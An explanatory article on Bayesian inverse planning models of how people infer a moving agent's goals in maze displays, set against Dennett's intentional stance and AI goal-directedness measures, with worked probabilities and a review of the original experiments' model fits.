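# Bayesian inverse planning models of human goal attribution as a benchmark for measures of agency

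## What are goal attribution models and goal-directedness measures?

Goal attribution is when a person judges that something has a goal, or which goal it has. People make such judgments even about a moving dot. For example, a viewer might watch a film of a dot in a rectangular room, seen from above. Letters mark three places the dot might be heading: A in the upper right corner, B in the lower right corner, and C somewhere else. A wall rises from the bottom edge between the dot and the right side of the room, with a gap partway up. The dot moves past the gap and goes around the top of the wall. If the viewer stops the film here, she concludes that the dot is probably not heading for B, because going through the gap would have been a shorter way there. If the wall had no gap, the same movements would give her no reason to rule out B.

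Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used scenes like this one to build and test a mathematical model of the viewer's reasoning. Such goal attribution models come from cognitive science. A separate line of research, mostly in artificial intelligence, has produced goal-directedness measures, which are formulas that score how much a system behaves like something pursuing a goal. The two lines share a good deal of mathematics and a philosophical origin, so people's judgments might be usable as a check on the formulas.

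To model the viewer's reasoning about the wall, Baker and colleagues describe the room as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem made up of states, actions, the effects of actions, and rewards or costs. The state records where the walls, the letters and the dot are. The dot can stay put or move one square in any of eight directions, and its moves always succeed. Until the dot reaches its goal, each step along the grid costs one unit, each diagonal step costs about 1.4, and staying put costs one. The lowest-cost plan is therefore to take the shortest path to the goal without pausing.

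A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A perfectly efficient dot would always step along a shortest path, but viewers expect less than that of anything they watch, so Baker and colleagues use a softmax policy, which takes better actions more often without taking them every time. The probability of action *a* in state *s*, for a dot with goal *g*, is proportional to

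exp(β × Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action: the cost the dot can expect to pay on its way to *g* if it starts with *a*, with a minus sign in front. The parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours good actions. At β = 0 the dot moves at random, and at very large β it always does the best thing.

Now take the moment when the dot stands before the gap, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that going round costs two units more than going through if the goal is B, and one unit less if the goal is A. With β = 1, a dot bound for B goes round with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. A dot bound for A does so with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. These two numbers are likelihoods. The likelihood of a goal is the probability of the movement the viewer saw, if that were the goal. The viewer also has a prior, the probability she gave each goal before the dot moved. Bayes'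 rule, the rule of probability for learning from evidence, combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each goal now that she has seen the movement:

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment).

If we ignore C and give A and B equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), about 0.86. If β is 2, it rises to 0.98, because a planner that reliable would hardly ever skip the gap if it were heading for B. If β is 0, it stays at one half, because a random walker's path holds no information about its destination. Inverse planning means working backwards in this way, from the dot's actions to the goal that would make a roughly rational planner act as it did.

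Suppose the dot goes round the wall and then turns down towards B after all. It may have changed its goal, had a subgoal at the top of the room, or planned badly. Which explanation the viewer prefers depends partly on β and partly on her goal prior, the probabilities she gives to possible goals before she sees any action. Possible goals include ones that change on the way and ones with subgoals that the dot has to visit first. Much of the skill in building these models lies in choosing this prior, because any path fits some goal perfectly, even if that goal is to visit each square on the path in order.

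### The intentional stance and the principle of rational action

Both lines of research cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a person might predict the moves of a chess computer. If she knows the program, she can take the design stance, following the program's instructions and assuming the machine works as designed. She could in principle take the physical stance, tracing the electrical currents through the circuits and applying the laws of physics, though this is useful mainly when something has broken. But the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in either way. Her remaining option is the intentional stance, in which she treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and expects it to play the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of winning.

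A decade later, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) described the procedure step by step. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The predictor assumes perfect rationality at first and revises that assumption downward as the facts require. In the maze models, lowering β is a formal counterpart of that revision.

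The later argument about benchmarks depends on how far attribution is relative to the observer. In Dennett's 1971 paper, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. The same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent and the physical stance as its repairman, without contradiction. Dennett did not think this makes attribution arbitrary. In 1981 he pointed out that one could define an "astrological system" as anything whose behaviour horoscopes predict, but that as far as anyone knows there are none. Many systems are predictable from the intentional stance, and Dennett counts each of them as a believer in the fullest sense. On his account belief is objective, but only someone who takes the intentional stance can discern it, and only the stance's success in prediction can confirm it.

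The psychological line also draws on research on infants. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) proposes that one-year-olds interpret actions without attributing mental states. Instead, they use the principle of rational action to relate the action, the goal state and the constraints of the situation. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) states the principle strictly: a goal state explains an action if and only if the action is the most justifiable one available towards that goal. In the displays used in this research, which are as simple as the maze, a small circle reaches a large one by jumping over a rectangle. While the rectangle is in the way, the jump makes sense as an approach to the large circle. If the rectangle is removed, the principle no longer allows that explanation of the same jump, because a straight path would do. The gap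 in the maze wall affects the viewer's interpretation in the same way.

Baker and colleagues turn a looser version of this principle into a numerical model. Under the strict principle, a goal cannot explain an inefficient action at all, but under a softmax policy it can, though less well than it explains an efficient one. Like Gergely and Csibra, they leave out beliefs, and their maze models assume that the dot knows the whole layout, including the gap. If the dot could not see the gap, its detour would not be evidence against B. Dennett's recipe allows for that kind of ignorance, as would a fuller model that Baker and colleagues sketch.

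### Which goal, whether a goal, and how strongly

Discussions of goal attribution conflate three questions: which goal a system has, whether it has one at all, and how strongly it pursues it. Inverse planning models like the maze model answer only the first. Baker and colleagues told viewers that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species moving towards goals, so viewers didn't have to decide whether a dot had a goal. The model also assumes a goal, since it uses Bayes' rule to divide a total probability of one among A, B and C. A low β would fit the path of a dead leaf blowing about the room tolerably well, but the model would still assign no probability to the leaf having no goal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and propose a further level of inference, at which an observer first chooses among intentional, animate and inanimate explanations of a motion.

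*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses whether to class a system as an agent at all, which inferring its intentions by inverse planning does not settle. Its measure compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. The agent description treats the system as optimising some function, while the device description maps inputs directly to outputs with no goal. The paper illustrates the contrast with examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain the parabola of its fall, which Newton's laws predict directly. The opposite holds for the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game go, because its mechanical description is a vast list of numbers while "it wants to win" is short. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are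 about equally simple.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask to what extent a system can be seen as optimising a goal. They distinguish this question from that of inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning relative of inverse planning, which looks for the goal a system is optimising. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a goal hypothesis predicts a policy better than random choice does. Suppose cheese is sometimes to a mouse's left and sometimes to its right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score, one that does so four times in five gets a lower score, and one that does so half the time scores zero.

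"Strongly" therefore refers to how much the goal helps predict behavior, and has little to do with how badly the mouse wants the cheese. A ravenous mouse with a poor nose would get a low score. How much the goal helps also depends on the alternative it is compared with. A thermostat's switching is far from random, and the hypothesis that it aims at a set temperature predicts the switching well, so it should score high against random choice. Against a simple reactive rule, the same hypothesis has almost no advantage, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent should stay near one half. Two sound measures can disagree about a thermostat because they compare the goal hypothesis with different alternatives.

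Whether a system has a goal and how well a goal describes its behavior need separate names here, because a person can answer one question without the other. She may be certain that a drunk man is trying to reach his front door, even though that goal predicts very little about his path. On Dennett's view, the first question may seem to reduce to the second. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay on an online forum for AI alignment research, concludes that people should stop debating whether AI systems will be agents and instead debate how much sense it makes to consider a given system one, based on the information they have. Orseau and colleagues hold something close to this view, since their probability is explicitly the subjective judgment of an observer with particular background knowledge.

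### People as a benchmark

Researchers need a ground truth to test a measure of goal-directedness, meaning a standard against which to check its scores. No established measure of goals exists to serve as that standard, so human judgment is the obvious candidate. Researchers could show people a range of behaviours, collect their goal attributions, compute the measure for the same behaviours, and see whether it ranks them as people do. Orseau and colleagues end their paper by saying it would be informative to investigate how far their measure matches human judgments.

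Inverse planning models would stand in for people in such a test. If a model reproduces human judgments closely, a researcher can apply it to far more behaviours than volunteers could rate. When the measure and the model disagree, she can also trace the disagreement to one of the model's assumptions, such as those about β or the prior, which she could not do with human ratings alone.

One doubt about this plan is how well the models describe people's judgments. Baker and colleagues call their goal priors much too simple to capture the range of goals that people attribute, and they leave open whether their findings extend beyond laboratory mazes. A simpler rival, the heading heuristic, takes an agent's goal to be whatever it has just moved towards. In many scenes it gives the same answers as inverse planning, so a good fit there doesn't show which of the two people use. Scenes with a gap can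 separate them. When the dot has cleared the wall and its latest steps lead equally towards A and B, the heuristic gives no reason to prefer either goal, while inverse planning still treats the detour as evidence against B. Even a model that passes every such test could be the wrong benchmark, if it reproduces judgments about which goal an agent has and the measure concerns whether the agent has a goal at all.

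The other doubt is whether people's goal attributions are a good standard, and a better model of those attributions would not settle it. *‘Obsessed with goals’*, by Csibra and Gergely, describes a strong and early human tendency to see behaviour as goal-directed, and argues that it serves prediction and social learning. A useful tendency can still lead people to attribute goals too often. Dennett describes an electrician who, explaining how to protect a water pump, said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. A measure that gave lightning a low score would disagree with the electrician, but would not obviously be wrong. Observers also disagree with one another. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on AI alignment, expects programmers to anthropomorphise a laptop much less than laypeople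 do, because they know how it works. Orseau and colleagues wanted a "mostly non-anthropocentric" definition of agency, so disagreement with people would not by itself refute theirs.

Dennett judges a goal description by how well it predicts a system's behavior, not by how many people agree with it. If a crowd sees a goal where a measure finds none, the intentional stance favors whichever description predicts the system better. Shah argues that a goal description's fit with everything a system has done so far does not explain why it should fit in circumstances nobody has seen, and he thinks arguments about danger from AI depend on those circumstances. jbkjr replies that one can require the description to hold in new situations, but grants that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. A viewer who rates the dot's goal at the end of a film does not have to give a description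 that holds in new situations.

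## How does an inverse planning model infer a goal from a path through a maze?

An inverse planning model starts with planning. For each place the dot might be heading, it calculates how a dot bound for that place would probably move from every square of the room. It then infers the goal by comparing these forecasts with the path in the film. Baker and colleagues describe the procedure mostly in words, and *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker's doctoral thesis (2012), gives the formulas.

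### Planning on the grid

The room is a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The dot has the nine actions and step costs already described, but walls can block some of the actions. A diagonal step costs exactly √2.

To forecast the dot's moves, the model needs the cost of each action counted all the way to the goal. It gets this by dynamic programming, which breaks one long problem into many small ones that refer to each other. Write V(s) for the value of square s, meaning the cost that a dot can expect to pay from there to its goal, with a minus sign in front. The value of an action combines the cost of the action itself with the value of the square s′ that it leads to:

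Q(s, a) = −cost(a) + V(s′).

The value of a square is the average of the values of its actions, weighted by how often the dot takes them:

V(s) = Σₐ P(a | s) × Q(s, a), where P(a | s) is the softmax policy.

In the maze, every move succeeds, so each action leads to exactly one square. In golf, which Baker and colleagues also describe as a Markov decision process, a shot can land in several places, so Q would have to average over them.

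V depends on Q and Q depends on V, so the model solves for both by value iteration. It starts with a guess for every square, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the dot is on a square next to the goal, β is 1, and the dot can only step onto the goal or stay. Starting from V = 0, both actions are worth −1, so the first pass gives V = −1. On the second pass, staying is worth −2 and stepping onto the goal is worth −1, so the dot stays with probability 0.27 and V falls to −1.27. The third pass gives −1.28, and further passes leave it there. V would be −1 if the dot always stepped straight onto the goal, so the other 0.28 is the expected loss from staying. With β = 2, V is about −1.11. With β = 0, the dot picks between the two actions at random and V is −2.

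The planner's estimate of a route's cost includes the chance that it will make mistakes along the way. The scale of β depends on the units of cost, because doubling every cost has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.

Participants were told that the dots were intelligent and that walls were solid, but not about step costs or noise. Baker and colleagues argue that people bring such assumptions to any action they watch, and they say future research should test the assumptions directly. They also leave open how the model's planner relates to what happens in a viewer's mind. Viewers might have a theory of how rational agents behave, or they might use their own planning to work out which goal would have produced the dot's path. The two accounts make the same predictions when people plan about as well as they expect others to. To tell them apart, Baker suggests looking for situations in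 which people's expectations of others differ from what they would do themselves.

### The fork and the road not taken

On the grid, the dot chooses one square at a time, and the probability of a whole path under a goal is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(path | goal) = P(step 1 | goal) × P(step 2 | goal) × …

This likelihood goes into Bayes' rule as before. Because the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, several slightly odd moves can count against a goal as heavily as one very odd move.

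The arithmetic is easier to follow if the route past the wall is a single choice, as in the earlier example, but this time with the full cost of each route. Suppose that going round the wall costs 10 in all if the goal is A and 12 if it is B, while going through the gap costs 11 for A and 8 for B. (These costs are invented.) The dot goes round. With β = 1, a dot bound for A does this with probability

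e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹) = 0.73,

and a dot bound for B does it with probability

e⁻¹² / (e⁻¹² + e⁻⁸) = 0.018.

If the viewer began with equal priors for A and B, the posterior for A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.018), or 0.98. Its value at other settings of β depends mostly on how seldom a dot bound for B would make such a mistake:

| β | Goes round if bound for A | Goes round if bound for B | Posterior for A |
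|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.0003 | above 0.999 |

The denominator of each likelihood includes the route that the dot did not take. Each likelihood therefore compares the length of the route around with the length of the route through, for the same goal, and the overall distance to the goal cancels. If A were fifty steps further away by either route, both lengths would rise by 50, the fraction would stay at 0.73, and the posterior would not change. The path is evidence against B because a dot heading there would have travelled 4 units further than it had to.

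Closing the gap leaves the dot only one way to go, so both likelihoods become 1 and the posterior for A falls back to one half. If the gap is instead moved so that both routes to B have length 12, the likelihood under B is 0.5 and the posterior for A is 0.59. The dot's movements are identical in all three rooms. Baker and colleagues call this a counterfactual inference because the viewer reasons about what a dot bound for B would have done instead.

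Going round the wall is stronger evidence for A than going through the gap is for B. If the dot had gone through the gap, the posterior for B would have been only 0.79 at β = 1. A dot bound for A loses just one unit by going through, so it would do so fairly often, while a dot bound for B would hardly ever go round. A rule that counted the gap as "the way to B" and the top of the wall as "the way to A" would miss this difference in strength.

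### Predicting the next path

The model can also forecast what the dot will do next. It takes the forecast for each goal and averages them, giving each goal the weight of its posterior:

P(next actions | past actions) = Σ P(next actions | goal) × P(goal | past actions),

where the sum runs over the goals. Put the dot back at the fork, with β = 1. Before the viewer had seen anything, the chance of its going round was the average of 0.73 and 0.018, about 0.37. Now that she has seen it go round once, the chance is 0.98 × 0.73 plus a negligible amount for B, about 0.71. It can't rise above 0.73 however many trips she watches, because even a dot that is certainly bound for A goes through the gap about a quarter of the time.

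The model can still make this forecast if someone moves the wall, because it keeps its posterior over goals and plans again with the new layout. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe contrast this with methods that learn from examples which actions go with which goal, in an earlier version of the work, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Those methods need many observations, and what they learn stops being useful when the environment changes in a way their examples didn't cover.

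### Goals that change

Everything so far assumes that the dot has one goal for the whole film. This is the simplest goal prior, and Baker and colleagues call the model that uses it M1. In their first experiment, the possible goals are the three marked letters, each with the same prior probability. M1 can account for a dot that strays from the shortest path only by treating the stray steps as noise.

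Suppose β is 2 and the dot, having gone around the wall, takes a step that is 18 times likelier if it is heading for B than for A. Most viewers would start to consider B. But under M1, the probability of B after the detour was about 0.0004, and multiplying the odds by 18 raises it only to 0.007.

M2 lets the goal change. Before each new step there is a probability γ that the dot draws a goal afresh, and otherwise it keeps the one it had:

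P(goal now = i | goal before = j) = (1 − γ) × [i = j] + γ × θᵢ.

The bracket is 1 if the two goals are the same and 0 if they differ, and θᵢ is the probability of drawing goal i, usually equal for all goals. A fresh draw can pick the old goal again, so with two equally likely goals and γ = 0.25, the chance that the goal changes at any step is 0.125.

Each time the dot moves, M2 shifts a little probability between the goals, then multiplies each goal's probability by the likelihood of the new step. After the detour, nearly all the probability is on A. The first operation moves 0.125 of it to B and leaves 0.875 on A. The new step multiplies B's share by 18 relative to A's, which gives 2.25 against 0.875, so the posterior for B is 0.72. The result depends a good deal on γ. At γ = 0.1, the same step would leave the viewer undecided, with B at 0.49.

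An earlier conference paper, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), defines γ differently, so that a change always leads to a different goal. Under that rule, γ = 0.25 gives B a probability of 0.86, the same as γ = 0.5 under the later rule. The 2007 paper also swaps the labels, so its M3 is the model with changing goals.

The heading heuristic, H, is M2 with γ set to 1. The dot draws a new goal before every step, so earlier steps carry no information about the present goal, and only the latest one counts. After the step towards B, H gives B a probability of 18/19, or 0.95. If the dot goes on taking steps of the same kind, the three models come to agree about B, but at different speeds:

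| Steps towards B after the detour | M1 | M2, γ = 0.25 | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

H becomes confident quickly but cannot become more confident as steps accumulate, and M2 becomes more confident than H at the second step. If the dot's next steps instead suit A and B equally, H immediately returns to one half, while M1 stays above 0.999 for A. M2's probability for A falls gradually, to 0.87 after one such step, 0.78 after two and 0.71 after three.

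The top row of the table shows that while the dot is choosing at the fork, H gives the same answer as M1 and fully accounts for the gap. It does so because Baker and colleagues build H from the same planned values as the other models. A step counts as a step towards B if it lies on a good route to B, whether or not it brings the dot closer in a straight line. H is therefore a stronger alternative to inverse planning than a rule based on headings alone, and it differs from inverse planning only in having no memory.

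A viewer may also want to know where the dot was heading when it went round the wall. M2 estimates this by combining a forward pass, which uses evidence from steps up to that moment, with a backward pass, which uses evidence from later steps. After three steps towards B, M2 assigns a probability of 0.997 to A having been the goal at the fork, even though B is almost certainly the current goal. Under M2, then, the dot changed its goal. M1 allows only one goal for the whole path, and after the same three steps it assigns B a probability of 0.69. If the goal was B all along, the detour was a mistake.

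### Subgoals, and why not every wiggle gets one

Under M3, the dot could instead have been heading for B all along but wanted to visit the top of the wall first. A goal in M3 is an ordered list of squares to reach, ending with the final goal. With probability κ, the dot adds a subgoal chosen evenly from all the squares in the room, and after each subgoal it adds another with probability κ. The probability of exactly n subgoals is therefore κⁿ(1 − κ). To score a path, the model splits it where the dot reaches each subgoal and scores each piece as a trip to the next square on the list. The probability of a final goal is the sum of the probabilities of all the lists that end there.

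The prior penalizes subgoals in two ways, so that the model can't explain every path by adding them. It multiplies the probability of a list with a subgoal by κ, and it spreads the probability of subgoals over the whole room, so any particular subgoal gets only a small share. If κ is 0.5 and 150 squares are free of walls, then "B by way of this square" starts with 1/300 of the probability of plain "B". The subgoal becomes the better explanation only if it makes the path more than 300 times as likely.

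As a rough rule, each unit of extra cost divides the probability of a path by e^β, which is about 7.4 at β = 2. If the dot takes two diagonal steps, out of line and back, instead of two straight ones, the path costs 0.83 units more and is about 5 times less likely. This is far below the factor of 300 at which a subgoal becomes as probable as noise, so noise is the more probable explanation under M3. A detour that costs 4 units more makes the path about 3,000 times less likely, and a subgoal on the detour is then about ten times more probable than noise.

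The same calculation makes it implausible that the dot's goal was to visit every square on the path in order. For a path of twelve squares, the penalty factor of 300 applies twelve times, once for each subgoal. A dot choosing at random among nine actions would match any given step one time in nine, so random movement explains the path far better than twelve subgoals do.

At the fork, M3 gives results between those of M1 and M2. Suppose that any of five squares near the top of the wall could be the subgoal, and that a dot bound for one of them would almost certainly go round. The probability of B is then about 0.25 after the first step towards it and 0.86 after the second. This calculation ignores lists with more than one subgoal, as Baker and colleagues do when they model their first experiment. M3 recovers from the detour more slowly than M2 because a subgoal somewhere in the room is a more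 specific hypothesis than a change of mind between two letters.

Small deviations are evidence for a subgoal if they recur in the same place. In M3, the goal stays the same from one film to the next, so the evidence from each film multiplies. Four trips from different starting points, each deviating by 0.83 units through the same square, make a subgoal there about 2.5 times more probable than noise. Four deviations in different places do not have this effect, because no single subgoal accounts for them all.

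The earliest version of the model already worked this way. Baker and colleagues showed observers a mouse running to a piece of cheese from four starting points. In one condition, the mouse always ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before turning towards the cheese. Its first run was the same as in the condition where it ran straight to the cheese, so observers could not distinguish the two conditions from that run alone. The evidence for the spot built up only over the later runs, and observers became more confident in a detour as it did.

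The prior in that version favours simple goals over goals with a required spot by a fixed factor, and it also spreads the probability of the latter over the many possible spots. Baker and colleagues also ran this version on the infant displays in which a small circle jumps to a large one. When the circle had been jumping over an obstacle, the model gave a high probability to a straight path once the obstacle was gone. When the circle had been jumping over nothing, the model inferred that it had to pass through a point on the curve, and gave the curved and straight paths nearly equal probability. Infants who had watched the needless jumps likewise looked about equally long at both paths, whereas those who had seen the obstacle looked longer at the curved one. The strict principle of rational action rules out the large circle as the goal of a needless jump, but the Bayesian model can keep it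 as the final goal and add a condition about the route.

M2 and M3 differ more in their predictions than in their explanations. M2 treats θ as unknown and updates it, so it can estimate from several films how often the dot heads for each place. But it does not represent the order of the visits. If a dot visited a spot and then went on to its final goal on every trip, M2 would infer that both places are common goals but would not predict that the spot comes first. M3 keeps the order because it is part of the goal.

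### The cost of richer priors

A richer prior also takes more computing. M1 with three letters requires solving three planning problems, one for each letter. M3 with at most one subgoal requires a plan for reaching each of about 150 squares and scoring about 450 lists that contain a subgoal. With two subgoals, the number of lists rises above 67,000. Baker solves all these problems exactly and remarks that real settings, with far more goals and states, will need approximate methods.

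These problems are still easy by the standards of computer science. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that the time needed to find the most probable goals under M1, M2 or M3 grows only moderately as the film gets longer. This is because each action depends on only a few other quantities, so an algorithm can process the film one piece at a time.

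Inferring the dot's goals is NP-hard if it can have many goals at once, all of which influence each action. NP-hard means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. Blokpoel and colleagues show this by taking an NP-hard puzzle, about whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at the same time, and rewriting it as a goal inference problem. Each goal stands for a true-or-false variable and each action for a condition. The problem stays hard even if the viewer sees just one action, but it becomes manageable if there are few goals or if one explanation is much more probable than the rest. M1, M2 and M3 can't represent a woman who crosses a room to fetch her keys while avoiding her boss and keeping an eye on a child, though inferring only three goals would not be very difficult computationally.

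Baker and colleagues propose that viewers also use Bayes' rule to choose among the priors. For each prior, the model calculates the probability of the experiment's full set of films, averaging over every goal and all settings of β, γ and κ. A prior that allows many kinds of path must spread its probability over all of them, so M2 and M3 are not automatically favoured over M1, although each includes it as a special case (with γ = 0 or κ = 0). Films with mostly straight paths would favour M1, while films in which dots repeatedly detour to the same spot would favour M3. The calculation uses only the films, not the viewers' ratings, so it gives a prediction of which prior the viewers used.

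## How closely did the models match people's judgments in the first maze experiments?

Baker and colleagues' 2009 study compared the models with the judgments of 55 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) subject pool. One group rated the dot's possible goals while its path was unfolding. A second group watched longer paths and judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. A third group watched several trips and predicted the route of the next one.

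The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and the participants' average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the points fall on a rising straight line when the two are plotted against each other, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. In M1 the agent has one fixed goal, in M2 its goal can change, and in M3 it can have subgoals. H is the heading heuristic.

| Task | Participants | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
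|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal as the path unfolds | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Goal in hindsight | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Prediction of a new path | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

An inverse planning model has the highest correlation in every row, always at least 0.95. But the best model is M2 in two rows and M3 in the third, and in the first row H's correlation is within 0.01 of the best.

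### Rating the goal while the dot is moving

The films in the first experiment showed the room with the wall, which was either solid or had a gap. A and B stayed in the right-hand corners, while C appeared in one of four places. For each layout, Baker and colleagues drew paths towards each letter, going round the wall or through the gap, which gave 36 combinations. They cut each path off at several points, such as after the third, seventh, tenth or eleventh step. Many paths began the same way, so removing duplicates left 99 films.

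When a film paused, the participant picked the most likely letter and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The researchers rescaled each participant's ratings to add up to one and averaged them over the 16 participants. They showed the shortest films first, so that nobody had seen how a path ended before rating its beginning. The dot left a visible trail, so participants did not have to remember where it had been.

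Participants began uncertain and became more confident as the path went on. With a solid wall, they gave A and B similar ratings until the dot had passed the wall, because the way round was the shortest route to both. When the wall had a gap but the dot was going round the wall anyway, they rated B much lower by the seventh step. The dot had moved identically in the two rooms, so a rule that used only its direction of travel could not have produced this difference. When the dot went through the gap instead, participants thought B most likely and A about half as likely. If it then turned towards A, they quickly switched to A.

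M2 reproduces these changes, including the effect of moving C. When C lay on the route through the gap, a dot taking that route raised C's rating and lowered A's and B's.

### What bootstrap cross-validation does

M2 includes M1 and H as special cases, so with the best parameters for a given set of ratings, it fits that set at least as well as they do. Baker and colleagues therefore used bootstrap cross-validation, which tests parameters on ratings that weren't used to choose them.

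Baker describes the procedure in his thesis. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program drew 50 data points at random, allowing repeats. It found the parameter values that gave each model its highest correlation on those points, then computed the correlation on the points it hadn't drawn. The table's entries are averages of this second correlation. If a model fits only because its extra parameter can adapt to chance patterns in the 50 points, its correlation drops on the others.

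In the first experiment, H did as well as M2 or better in about 3 per cent of the rounds (p = 0.032), so M2's small lead was fairly consistent.

This procedure resamples ratings that the researchers had already averaged over participants. The held-out ratings come from the same 16 people and the same few rooms as the fitted ratings, and may even come from the same path one step later. The procedure guards against overfitting, but it cannot estimate how well the models would do with new people or in a different kind of room.

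### The tenth and eleventh steps

In most of the films, the dot's latest step favours the same goal as its whole path does, so the models make similar predictions and all do well on these easy cases. H's correlation of 0.96 therefore does not mean that participants ignored the early part of a path.

H's predictions differ from those of M1, M2 and M3 in the films that have a gap in the wall and stop after the tenth or eleventh step, when the dot has just passed the wall. The tenth step always fits A and B equally well, and H uses only that step, so it gives them nearly equal probability whichever way the dot came. Participants who had seen the dot go round the wall rated A nearly twice as likely as B, and M1, M2 and M3 also favour A.

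In some films the eleventh step again fits both letters, and participants continued to favour A. In others it leads clearly towards B, and participants changed their answer to B. Only M2 matches the participants' answers in both cases. H matches them only in the second case, and M1 only in the first, because M1 still favours A after the dot has turned towards B. M3 shifts towards B in the second case, but weakly.

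These films contain all of H's large errors and most of M1's and M3's, but they have little effect on the overall correlation. Suppose participants rule out C and split their ratings two to one between A and B, while H splits them evenly. H is then off by about 0.17 on both A and B. Errors of that size in a few films hardly lower a correlation over 99 films, many of which have one letter rated near 1 and another near 0.

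The tenth and eleventh steps are therefore better evidence against H than M2's lead of 0.01, because they show that participants used the whole path. But the trail was on the screen, so participants could see the detour when they made their rating. The experiment does not show whether people would weigh the early steps the same way from memory.

### Judging the goal in hindsight

In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues showed each path up to its longest cut-off point, then marked an earlier point on it with a red cross. Sixteen new participants rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at the cross. To limit the number of films to 95, the researchers left out the tenth step, one of the two that had most clearly shown H's weaknesses.

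M1 and M3 do badly here because they assume that the final goal stays the same for the whole path, so they give the same answer wherever the cross is. Participants, however, were less certain about early points than about late ones, and their ratings approached the goal suggested by the end of the path as the cross moved along it. M2 and H both allow the goal at the cross to differ from the goal at the end. M2 also uses the steps before and after the cross, and it did better than H in more than 98 per cent of the resampling rounds.

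In their 2007 report of the same experiment, Baker and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 for the subgoal model instead of 0.58, presumably because they had built that version a little differently. The models ranked in the same order.

In the 2007 report, participants' hindsight ratings correlated at 0.89 with the other group's ratings of the same moments in the first experiment. Those earlier ratings alone therefore predicted the hindsight ratings almost as well as H did. M2's correlation of 0.95 improves on that baseline, but by less than it improves on M1's 0.57.

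### Predicting a path from a new starting point

The third experiment was designed to make people infer subgoals. Each film showed a complete trip to the only visible goal, a small orange triangle. The dot either took the shortest route or went out of its way to pass through a particular unmarked square. The eight conditions covered every combination of route, whether the room had a wall, and whether the square was far from the triangle or nearer to it.

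In each condition, participants watched four trips by the same alien from different starting points. After each trip, they saw two paths the alien might take from a new starting point, one direct and one through the square, and rated which was more likely on a nine-point scale. The experiment produced 32 average ratings, far fewer than the other two experiments.

After watching the dot make detours, participants expected another one, more strongly with each trip. Longer detours had a greater effect. In the rooms with a wall, the shortest routes also passed through a common point because the dot had to get round the wall, so participants did not take this as a sign of a subgoal. They were least inclined to expect a detour when there was no wall and the direct trips had no point in common.

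M3 reproduces all of these effects. M1 always predicts the direct path, regardless of the earlier trips, so its correlation with people's judgments is close to zero. M2 and H could not make such predictions until the researchers extended them, and the extended versions still had correlations of only 0.54 because neither represents the order in which the dot visits the square and the triangle.

### No single prior and no single β

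M2 fits best in the first two experiments but fails in the third, where M3 fits best. M3 does no better than M1 in the second experiment. To predict ratings in a new experiment, a researcher would need to know in advance which prior the participants would use.

Baker and colleagues propose that participants use Bayes' rule to choose the prior based on the films. The next table gives the logarithm of the probability of each experiment's films under each model, so values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

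| Experiment | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −773.6 | −641.9 | −651.6 | −778.5 |
| 2 | −1118.5 | −832.4 | −860.1 | −1068.1 |
| 3 | −457.2 | −294.3 | −236.5 | −391.5 |

In each experiment, the model that assigns the films the highest probability also fits the participants' ratings best. The two rankings do not agree below first place. In the first experiment, H assigns the films the lowest probability but fits the ratings second best. In the second, M3 assigns the films a far higher probability than H does, but H fits the ratings far better. The proposal has only three successes, all found after the ratings were collected.

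If this explanation is right, human ratings are harder to use as a benchmark, because the rating of a single film would depend partly on the rest of the set. The researchers chose which films to draw, including those that make M2 or M3 more probable. A participant who had seen many repeated detours would judge an ambiguous path differently from one who had not.

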